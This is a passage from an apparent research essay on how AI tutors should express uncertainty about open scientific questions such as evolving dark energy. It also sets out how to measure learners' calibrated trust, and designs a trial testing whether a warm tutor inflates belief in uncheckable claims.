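The easiest mistake for a tutor to make in expressing uncertainty is to treat a repeated result as independent confirmation. *Present Day Cosmic Acceleration from SDSS and DESI BAO* (2026) puts the evidence from DESI's first data release that dark energy changes over time at 2.5, 3.5 or 3.9 sigma, depending on the supernova catalogue. Each figure was 0.3 higher in the second release, but that release includes the observations from the first, as *An E-value Reanalysis of DESI's Dynamical Dark Energy Signal* (2026) points out, and a sigma changes its meaning when analysts rerun the same test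 each time more data arrive. The supernova catalogues aren't fully separate either. *Stable cosmology under flexible covariances* (Kolonia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.5 between two of them, plausibly because they share supernovae. By contrast, two teams announced the original evidence for dark energy in 1998, according to Quanta Magazine.

The strength of the evidence has also changed. The highest figure, 4.2 sigma, relied on supernovae from the Dark Energy Survey and fell to 3.2 when the survey recalibrated them. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Study of dynamical dark energy*, tried five formulas for how dark energy might change, with three supernova catalogues, and got results from 2.1 to 3.7 sigma. In *SPT-3G D1* (2026), which adds data from the South Pole Telescope, two of the three catalogues give less than 3 sigma.

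Specialists read these numbers differently. *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026) still calls the evidence convincing at 3.2 to 3.4 sigma, while *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (2026) describes an analysis that found no evidence. Kolonia and colleagues tested whether astronomers had misjudged the errors in their data, and the preference for dark energy that changes over time remained.

A tutor that skims a source will lose much of its uncertainty. The headline of Lea (2026), *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, includes "may", but the one-line description attached to the same web page omits it and states that the catalogue indicates dark energy is changing over time.

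### Three answers to one question

Suppose our learner asks whether dark energy is weakening. A confident tutor might reply:

> Yes, dark energy, the push behind the universe's expansion, is weakening. A survey called DESI showed this by mapping millions of galaxies.

She could conclude from this answer that the matter is settled. She learns the survey's name and could look it up, but the answer gives her no reason to. If DESI's full map favours constant dark energy, she will either miss the news or wonder what else the tutor got wrong.

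A tutor that hedges throughout might reply:

> Some results seem to suggest that dark energy might be weakening, but they could be wrong, and I may be mistaken too. It's worth checking other sources.

Nothing the tutor says here is false, but it is so general that the tutor could say almost the same about the quantum theorem or a pendulum. She can't tell from it whether the tutor has forgotten the answer or cosmologists don't have one, which way the evidence leans, or what she should look for in other sources.

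A tutor that describes the evidence might reply:

> Cosmologists don't know yet whether dark energy is weakening, and they disagree about how to read the evidence. In 2025 the DESI collaboration, which maps galaxies, reported that weakening dark energy fits the data better than constant dark energy. That result combines DESI's map with exploding stars and the afterglow of the Big Bang, and its strength depends on which exploding stars you include. It now stands at roughly three sigma, down from as much as four, and physicists usually want five. DESI has finished a bigger map, and analyzing it should provide the best test so far. I looked this up in December 2026.

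The learner can now infer that the tutor is unsure because the field is, not because its memory is unreliable. She knows which view the evidence favors, why it might be wrong and what could settle the question. She can search for "DESI" and "supernovae" to check the tutor's account of the dispute, and she can use the date to decide when to ask again.

A learner who hears that the evidence against constant dark energy is three sigma may misread it. If she looks up the term, she will find that chance alone would produce a result that strong about once in 370 tries if dark energy were constant. She may conclude that there is only one chance in 370 that dark energy is constant. That doesn't follow, because it leaves out how plausible constant dark energy was beforehand and whether the measurements have hidden errors. A good tutor would expect this mistake and be ready to explain it.

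The third answer is the best of these, but the support for it comes mainly from argument. No study seems to have given learners these three kinds of answer about an open question and measured what they believed. The closest test is one version of Warren and colleagues' screenshots, which combined source icons with a sentence on whether the sources agreed. People rated this version highest for giving them enough information to judge the answer, at 3.50 out of 5, but it did not change how accurate they thought the answer was any more than the other indicators did.

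The third answer is also the longest, and Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that length alone will make it more convincing. Its details would be just as persuasive if they were wrong. For example, a tutor whose data ends in mid-2025 could say just as carefully that the evidence stands at 4.2 sigma and is growing. So the tutor should search before it answers, and start with the most important sentence in case the learner reads no further.

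### Three objections

One objection, which simple arithmetic supports, is that hedging every answer is no more informative than hedging none. Of 100 research answers from the invented tutor, 75 are right. If it hedges 15 of the 25 wrong answers and 15 of the 75 right ones, half of its hedged answers are right, compared with 60 of the other 70, or 86 percent. A learner who notices the hedges can adjust her belief a good deal. If the tutor hedges all 100, she can only give every answer the same 75 percent chance of being right.

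The closest test is Bo and colleagues' study, in which the tutor added a disclaimer to every reply. The disclaimers may have helped a little, which is possible if students had been trusting the tutor's replies too much in general. But the study covered only one assignment, and no study here followed learners long enough to see whether they stop noticing such disclaimers.

Candour may also win trust, so a tutor that admits doubt about dark energy could become more persuasive on everything else. Van der Bles and colleagues measured trust in the source and found that admitting uncertainty did not raise it. Bo and colleagues found something closer to a rise when they showed some students the tutor's instructions or a summary of its goals and limits beforehand. These students expected the tutor to be more helpful than the others did, but their ratings fell further once they had used it.

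A rise in trust would be fine if the tutor hedged where it was likely to be wrong, since its unhedged statements would then deserve more belief. Zhou and colleagues found that people interpret a hedge relative to the speaker's usual confidence, which suggests that learners might make this adjustment. But our learner could take the absence of a hedge as a guarantee. A tutor that hedges carefully about dark energy, which the news has covered heavily, may still misstate a less famous result without hedging.

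The last objection, and the most important for rapport, is that a friendly voice may weaken a warning. A tutor could say, "Ooh, lovely question! Nobody's totally sure yet, and that's what makes it so exciting!" This is true, but the learner might remember the excitement and forget the doubt. It is also plausible that she would take a warning more seriously from a tutor she thinks is on her side. None of the experiments on hedges, disclaimers or labels also varied the tutor's warmth, so they can't show which happens. The Tokyo pupils turned to the cartoon fox more often after a warning that it could make mistakes, but nobody asked them whether they liked the fox.

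## How to measure whether learners' trust is calibrated

A learner may trust a tutor's answers too much even when the tutor expresses uncertainty well, because she may interpret its wording differently than the designers intended. Researchers therefore have to measure the tutor's calibration and the learner's separately. In both cases, good calibration means that about 80 percent of the answers rated 80 percent likely to be right are right.

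A learner's trust and a tutor's stated confidence can each be calibrated without the other. Suppose the tutor states 90 percent confidence in every research answer and is right 75 times in 100. A learner who has learned to subtract 15 points is calibrated, although the tutor isn't. A learner who accepts the 90 percent figure is as overconfident as the tutor. In practice, learners who accept a tutor's stated confidence will often be overconfident, because *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average, as people's does.

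### Scoring belief against accuracy

The simplest way to measure the learner's calibration is to ask her, after each answer, how likely it is to be right. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for weather forecasts in 1950 that works equally well here:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (b − o)²

N is the number of answers, b is the learner's belief that an answer is right, from 0 to 1, and o is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A perfect score is 0, and someone who says 50 percent every time gets 0.25.

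In the running example, the tutor is right on 75 of 100 research answers, and the friendly tutor's learner is 90 percent confident in each one. She is off by 0.1 on the 75 right answers and by 0.9 on the 25 wrong ones, so her score is (75 × 0.01 + 25 × 0.81)/100 = 0.21. The curt tutor's learner, who is 85 percent confident in each answer, scores about 0.198. A learner who was 75 percent confident in each answer would score about 0.188.

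These scores are close together because most of each one comes from the learner not knowing which answers are wrong. Another learner might give 95 percent to 60 answers, 57 of them right, and 45 percent to the other 40, 18 of them right. She would score about 0.128. She is no better calibrated than the learner who says 75 percent every time, but she is much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score depends on both skills, so a trial that reported only that score could easily miss a rapport effect of 5 points.

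Expected calibration error, or ECE, leaves out the second skill. Steyvers and colleagues used it in their study of how people judge a model's answers. Researchers sort the answers into bins by how strongly the learner believed them, take the gap between average belief and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |average belief − accuracy|

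Here n is the number of answers in a bin. Suppose a learner is 95 percent confident in each of 60 physics answers, of which 57 are right, and 90 percent confident in each of 40 research answers, of which 30 are right. The gaps between her confidence and the answers' accuracy are 0 and 0.15. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the 100 answers gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06.

ECE can miss the error that matters here, because too much trust in one kind of claim can cancel out too little trust in another. Suppose a learner is 90 percent confident in every answer, and has heard 300 physics answers (285 right) and 100 research answers (75 right). All 400 answers fall into one bin, where 360, or 90 percent, are right, so her ECE is zero. Yet she trusts the research answers 15 points too much and the physics answers 5 points too little. Researchers should therefore calculate ECE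 separately for each kind of claim. They also need many ratings from each learner to score individuals. Steyvers and colleagues' participants rated only 40 answers each, which was too few, so the researchers calculated ECE for whole groups.

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between a model's calibration and people's the calibration gap. In their example, a model gives its wrong answer to a multiple-choice question a 46 percent chance of being right, while someone who has read its explanation puts the chance at 95 percent. For our tutor, suppose its internal confidence in its research answers averages 80 percent. It is then overconfident by 5 points and the friendly tutor's learner by 15, so the gap is 10. Better wording could close that gap, but it would leave the 5 points that come from the tutor's own overconfidence.

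### Scoring what learners do

Beliefs are awkward to collect during a lesson, and many researchers measure reliance instead. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two measures that require the learner to answer both before and after she hears the tutor's answer. Relative AI reliance is how often she switches to the tutor's answer when her first answer was wrong and the tutor's was right. Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her first answer when it was right and the tutor's was wrong.

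Suppose a learner answers 60 yes-or-no questions before seeing the tutor's answers, and the tutor agrees with her on 30. Schemmer and colleagues discard those 30 because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes, reliance can't be inferred when the first answer matches the advice. On 20 of the other 30, she was wrong and the tutor was right. She switched to the tutor's answer on 14 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 14/20, or 0.70. On the remaining 10, she was right and the tutor was wrong. She kept her answer on 4, so her relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.40.

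How often learners accept correct advice and how often they reject incorrect advice can only be interpreted together. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that used examples made people better at accepting correct advice but worse at rejecting incorrect advice. The first result alone would make the examples look successful, when people may simply have become more likely to agree.

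A measure that discards cases of agreement can't record when a tutor strengthens a learner's belief in a frontier claim. If our learner guesses that dark energy is weakening and the tutor flatly says yes, her answer doesn't change, but she may now be convinced of it. The older approach counts every wrong answer she ends up sharing with the tutor as over-reliance, even if she held it first. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that ten used each approach and two used another. Asking learners how strongly they believe a claim before and after the tutor's answer records changes in their confidence even when their answer stays the same.

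Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) raise a deeper objection in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. The usual definition of overreliance includes following wrong advice even when following it was the person's best bet. Suppose a learner and her tutor disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the tutor is right on 75 of them. The learner can't tell which 75, and follows the tutor on 80 questions at random. She accepts about 60 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and is right on about 65 questions overall. Accepting wrong answers caused 20 of her 35 errors, so she seems to rely on the tutor too much, but she would have been right on 75 questions if she had followed it every time.

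Guo and colleagues measure how far people fall short of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They split this shortfall into a loss from relying on advice too much or too little and a loss from failing to tell good advice from bad. A study of rapport needs to make the same distinction. However, Guo and colleagues' framework assumes that people must choose between two answers, and our learner can remain undecided about the dark energy question.

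### Why a trust questionnaire is not enough

Asking learners how much they trust the tutor would be far easier, and questionnaires do detect some real differences in trust. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a 12-item scale of trust in automation and a three-item short form, and scores on both change when researchers make a system more or less trustworthy. But in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust scale explained only about 18 percent of the variation in how often people followed an AI's advice.

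In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, a trust questionnaire did not detect a change in behaviour. Two hundred people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, before and after seeing advice from an AI system. When the system highlighted the words behind its verdict, people took its correct advice 38.9 percent of the time, compared with 29.6 percent without highlights. How often they rejected its wrong advice did not change significantly. Their trust ratings were nearly the same, at 4.40 with highlights and 4.45 without.

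Trust ratings can also reflect something other than accuracy. In an experiment in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), people who never learned the correct answers gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them, but not to advisers who were more accurate. Our learner, who cannot check claims about dark energy, is in the same position. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, people's trust fell when an AI's advice got worse and did not return to its original level when the advice improved.

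Warmth can also distort questionnaire scores. One of the four statements in Schemmer and colleagues' questionnaire was "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind." A learner who is fond of her tutor would agree more strongly, which would raise her score even if she believed its claims about physics no more than before.

Researchers also cannot rely on a learner to judge whether her own trust is about right. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* asked people to make this judgment, but notes that assessing calibration directly requires independent evidence of how well the system performs. A learner who had that evidence for the tutor's research answers would not need to trust them. The usual alternative, according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), is to vary how trustworthy a system is and see whether people's reliance changes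 accordingly.

### Readier to say yes, or worse at telling?

If learners accept more false claims from a warm tutor, warmth may have made them worse at telling true claims from false ones, or more inclined to accept any claim. Signal detection theory separates these two effects. It assumes that each claim seems more or less plausible to the learner, that true claims seem more plausible on average, and that she accepts any claim above some threshold of plausibility. Sensitivity, written d′, is the difference between the average plausibility of true and false claims, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of her threshold, and a negative value means that she is biased towards accepting claims.

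Let H be the share of true claims she accepts and F the share of false ones. The function z turns a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so that z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

Here are invented results for learners with a warm and a neutral tutor:

| Tutor | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
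| Warm | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Neutral | 72% | 48% | 0.63 | −0.27 |

For the warm tutor, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.60) is 0.25. Their difference is 0.59, and half their sum, with the sign reversed, is −0.55. For the neutral tutor, the two values are 0.58 and −0.05.

The 12-point rise in false claims accepted mainly reflects a shift in criterion, as warmth made learners readier to say yes to true and false claims alike. Sensitivity hardly differed. Shown one true and one false claim, a learner would find the true one more plausible about 66 percent of the time with the warm tutor and 67 percent with the neutral one. With 1,000 independent judgements of true claims and 1,000 of false ones for each tutor, the standard error would be about 0.06 on each sensitivity and 0.03 on each criterion, so chance could easily explain the difference in sensitivity but not the difference in criterion.

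Accepting claims more readily can improve learners' overall accuracy. If the tutor is right 75 percent of the time, the warm tutor's learners accept 60 true claims in every 100 and reject 10 false ones, so they judge 70 correctly, compared with 67 for the neutral tutor's learners. The two groups do equally well when the tutor is right 60 percent of the time, and below that the neutral group does better. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found the same pattern in a general model of advice-taking, in which a tendency to accept advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person. But even when the tutor is right 75 percent of the time, the warm tutor's learners form 15 false beliefs per 100 claims instead of 12, which matters more if a false belief does more harm than a missed truth.

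Real people are often too reluctant to accept an AI's answers. Across ten sets of data on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos, Berger and colleagues found that people who had disagreed with an AI switched to its answer 34 percent of the time when it was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. These rates give a criterion of about +0.63. However, those people had already chosen an answer, while our learner seldom has a prior opinion on cosmology.

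*The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports an experiment similar to the invented one. People agreed with a warm chatbot more than with a neutral one, but the increase was significant only for wrong answers. Warmth made no difference to whether they checked the answers, and only seven participants mentioned the warmth. These results give premise 3 some support, but they don't show that warmth impairs judgement, because an increase that is significant only for wrong answers may still be about the same size for right ones. Comparing sensitivity and criterion would settle whether warmth impairs judgement. Students who used Pak and colleagues' polite chatbot, by contrast, were slightly better at telling true answers from false ones.

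The calculation fails for a learner who accepts every true claim, because z(1) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used signal detection to test whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, and it includes a correction for this problem. Applied here, the correction adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of claims, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5/11, or about 95 percent.

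Researchers can apply the same signal detection analysis to the tutor. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, argues that expected calibration error (ECE) mixes a model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones with its general tendency to sound sure. The paper uses signal detection to separate the two.

### When nobody knows the answer

Researchers can calculate all these scores only if they know which claims are true, and for dark energy nobody does. They can still measure how warmth affects trust. If 65 percent of learners accept a claim from a warm tutor and 60 percent accept the same claim from a neutral one, with the same hedges and the same track record, warmth raised acceptance by 5 percentage points, whether or not the claim is true. Researchers need to know if it is true only to judge whether 60 percent was already too many.

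One way to measure calibration is to use claims that specialists have settled but learners can't assess, such as a theorem in quantum computing. These are easy to find. Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier work in which people without specialist training got only 35 percent of expert-level multiple-choice questions right. Researchers can also mark the answers the same day. But a tutor does better on settled questions than on open ones, because the answers are in its training data, so learners' trust will look better founded than it would on open questions. Learners could also look the answers up unless the researchers stop them, which would make the lesson less natural.

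Unpublished results avoid both problems, since neither the tutor nor a search engine has access to them. A cosmology group might share a finding in confidence, and the researchers studying trust would score learners' beliefs once it was published. But the tutor would then be predicting results rather than reporting them. Teams are also more likely to publish and share clear findings, so the sample would overrepresent them. And a new result can be wrong. A learner scored in 2025 against DESI's published analysis would have earned credit for believing something that cosmologists still dispute.

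A harder test is to ask learners whether a published finding will hold up when another laboratory repeats the experiment, then score their answers against the result. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration reported the results of repeating 100 psychology studies. Ninety-seven percent of the originals had found a statistically significant effect, compared with 36 percent of the repeats. A tutor that had learned only the originals would have been badly overconfident. However, people choose cheap, quick studies to repeat, which favours psychology over cosmology, and they often choose ones they already doubt. A failed repeat may also mean the second team did something differently.

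When a claim won't be settled for years, researchers can compare learners with specialists. Suppose a survey of cosmologists found a median probability of 50 percent that dark energy is weakening, with the middle half of answers between 20 and 75 percent (invented figures). A learner who says 90 percent is more confident of this than most of the specialists. If she states a probability b and the true probability is q, her expected Brier score is (b − q)² + q(1 − q), and only the first term depends on her answer. Using the specialists' median for q, that term is 0.16. This method suits dark energy best, but it measures agreement with specialists, who may share a mistake. The result also depends on who counts as a specialist and who replies to the survey.

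A trial could instead fix the tutor's accuracy by design. The tutor tells a randomly chosen half of the learners that dark energy is weakening and the other half that it is constant. If exactly one of these statements is true, the tutor is right for half the learners, and researchers don't need to know which half. If both groups are 85 percent confident in what they heard, learners over-trust the tutor by 35 percentage points on average. This method measures how credulous learners are, not how well their trust fits any real tutor, and it requires deliberately misinforming some of them.

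For a first trial, claims that specialists have already settled seem to be the best main measure, because every learner gets a score and the errors are known for certain. A smaller set of unpublished results would show whether the pattern holds for questions that science has not yet settled.

### The missing trial

The trial has to vary warmth, the length of contact and whether the learner can check the claim. Researchers could, for example, recruit adults for eight weeks of physics lessons and randomly assign each a warm or a neutral tutor. They would also randomly assign each learner to be tested after the first lesson or the last. Randomizing the test time matters because people who sign up for eight weeks differ from people who sign up for an hour. At the test, the tutor makes some claims that learners can check using what they know and others that they can't. Jones and colleagues' design,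 which varied an adviser's record and whether people learned the correct answers, is a good one to extend.

It is difficult to vary a tutor's warmth while keeping everything else equal. Making a model warmer can also make it less accurate, so two separately built tutors might give different physics answers. It is safer to have one model write every answer and then change only the tone in a second step. Raters who don't know the purpose of the study would then check that samples match in facts, length and hedging. An accidental difference in hedging could outweigh the effect of warmth, since players in Zhou and colleagues' study responded far more to how sure an agent sounded than to a friendly greeting. Every lesson should end by showing learners which of the tutor's answers were right, so that both groups notice the same mistakes in its track record.

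Let A be the share of claims that learners accept. The quantity sought is

D = (A warm − A neutral, uncheckable) − (A warm − A neutral, checkable)

Suppose that after eight weeks learners accept 65 percent of uncheckable claims from the warm tutor and 60 percent from the neutral one. For checkable claims, the figures are 72 and 71 percent. D is the difference between the tutors on uncheckable claims minus the difference on checkable ones, or 5 − 1 = 4 points. If D was zero after the first lesson, it has grown by 4 points as learners spent more time with the tutors.

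D subtracts warmth's effect on acceptance of checkable claims from its effect on acceptance of uncheckable ones. This removes any general habit of agreeing with a friendly tutor and leaves what warmth adds when the learner can't test a claim. But D can mislead on its own. If warmth raised acceptance of every claim by 10 points, D would be zero despite a large rapport effect. The same would happen if learners didn't check the checkable claims, as most of Li and colleagues' statistics learners seem not to have done. Researchers should therefore publish both effects and record who checked. They should also use both true and false claims, because if learners accept 97 percent of true checkable claims from the neutral tutor, warmth can barely raise that figure, and D will be too large.

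Even this design doesn't fully isolate rapport, because the warm tutor still uses warm wording when it makes the claim. To separate the two, researchers could have some of the warm tutor's learners hear the last session's claims from an equally warm tutor that has a new name and doesn't remember the learners. The researchers would tell them that the new tutor runs on the same model and has the same track record. If learners believed the familiar tutor more than the new one, rapport would be the most likely reason.

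Learners should answer on a separate page that the tutor can't see, or some will agree with the tutor out of politeness. Another group should rate the claims without hearing them from a tutor, to show how many people would believe them anyway.

### How many learners it takes

Suppose each learner judges one uncheckable claim, and the researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 60 and 65 percent acceptance at the usual 5 percent significance level. The number needed with each tutor is

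n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.65, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2275)/0.0025, or about 1,470 learners per tutor and 2,940 in all.

Detecting D takes many more learners because it is a difference between two differences, so it includes chance variation from four groups instead of two. If each learner still judged only one claim, and acceptance of checkable claims were similar, detecting a D of 5 points would take about 2,940 learners in each of the four groups, or nearly 12,000 in total. Detecting 5 points of growth would take eight groups and about 47,000 learners. In each case, detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many learners.

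Nobody will run eight weeks of lessons for 47,000 people, so each learner must judge many claims. The gain is smaller than it seems, because some people are trusting about everything and their answers resemble one another. If r is the correlation between two answers from the same person, k claims each reduce the number needed to

n × [1 + (k − 1)r]/k

If each learner judges 20 claims and the correlation between one learner's judgments is 0.2 (a guess), the study needs about 350 learners per tutor instead of 1,470. At that correlation, adding more claims per learner would never reduce the number of learners needed below about 290 per tutor.

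The resemblance helps when measuring D, because when the same learner judges 20 claims of each kind, her general trustfulness affects both and cancels in the subtraction. Detecting a D of 5 points would then take only about 120 learners per tutor, and detecting growth of 5 points would take about 940 in all. Detecting growth of 2.5 points, which seems more realistic given how small the effects of warmth have been so far, would take about 3,760, less than twice the size of Kirk and colleagues' four-week study. These estimates assume that people who readily believe uncheckable claims believe checkable ones just as readily. If those are partly separate traits, more learners would be needed.

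Forty claims are a lot to judge in one sitting, and learners may start to suspect a test. Each learner should also get a different set of claims, drawn from a pool of a few hundred. If everyone judged the same 20 and the tutor's warmth happened to have a strong effect on trust in three of them, the result would reflect those three rather than claims in general.

### Dropout and checks

People who find a neutral tutor dull will leave sooner, so those who stay may be unusually keen or unusually trusting. Suppose 10 percent of learners leave the warm tutor and 20 percent leave the neutral one, and those who remain accept 65 and 60 percent of claims respectively. If the leavers could have accepted anywhere from none to all of the claims, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from 9.5 points lower with the warm tutor to 20.5 points higher. Those are extremes, but they show how easily dropout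 could hide a 5-point effect or create one. Researchers should test everyone they recruited, including those who quit, and pay people for taking the final test however few lessons they finished. School software would be a poor setting, since so few pupils use it regularly.

The trial also has to confirm that the warm tutor produced rapport. Sun and Wang's participants hardly noticed the difference between a complimentary chatbot and a neutral one, and a null result from such a weak contrast would mean little. After judging the claims, learners should rate how attentive and friendly the tutor was and how smoothly the lessons went. Asking earlier might hint at the purpose of the study. Learners should also rate how sure the tutor sounded, and those ratings should match across the groups. The analysis should keep learners who felt no warmth, because their reaction is part of the warm tutor's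 effect and removing them would undo the random assignment.

Raees and Papangelis found that research on appropriate reliance has mostly scored single interactions and rarely examined how reliance develops. A short test every fortnight would track that development, though each test gives learners another reason to be wary. Testing a different random subset of learners each time would reduce this effect.

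### Planted falsehoods, debriefing and children

A good tutor makes too few mistakes to study, so researchers will have to plant some. Jones and colleagues told their undergraduates in advance that the study involved deception and that the adviser might be wrong, and afterwards gave them the correct answer to every question. But their undergraduates only did a few minutes of puzzles. A learner who has worked with a tutor for eight weeks has more reason to feel betrayed, and a false statement about friction could confuse her in later lessons.

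Researchers should therefore choose false claims from outside the course, avoid subjects learners might act on, such as medicine, and present the claims only in the test session. The need to correct these claims is another reason to test separate groups after the first and last lessons. If the same learners took both tests, researchers would have to either correct the false claims after the first test, which would put learners on their guard, or leave them uncorrected for two months.

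Repetition makes a claim feel truer, so a debriefing that lists the false claims may reinforce them, even if it calls each one false. It would be better to state what is true, explain how it is known and link to a source, then ask the learners again a week later to see whether the correction held. Learners also need to be told that the ordinary physics lessons were sound, or they may reject those too. Some will be sorry to lose the tutor, as Kirk and colleagues' participants were, so the researchers should announce the last session in advance.

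The case for planting falsehoods is much weaker with children. Even if a parent consents and the child agrees, a ten-year-old can't weigh what it means for a friendly teacher to mislead her on purpose. In England, a tutor designed to form a bond with pupils would also conflict with the Department for Education's standards. Researchers could still give children only true claims, some that specialists have settled and some about open questions, and test whether their belief falls when the tutor says that nobody knows yet. This wouldn't show how many false claims children would accept, and neither would a trial with adults, since younger children may treat a warm tutor quite differently.
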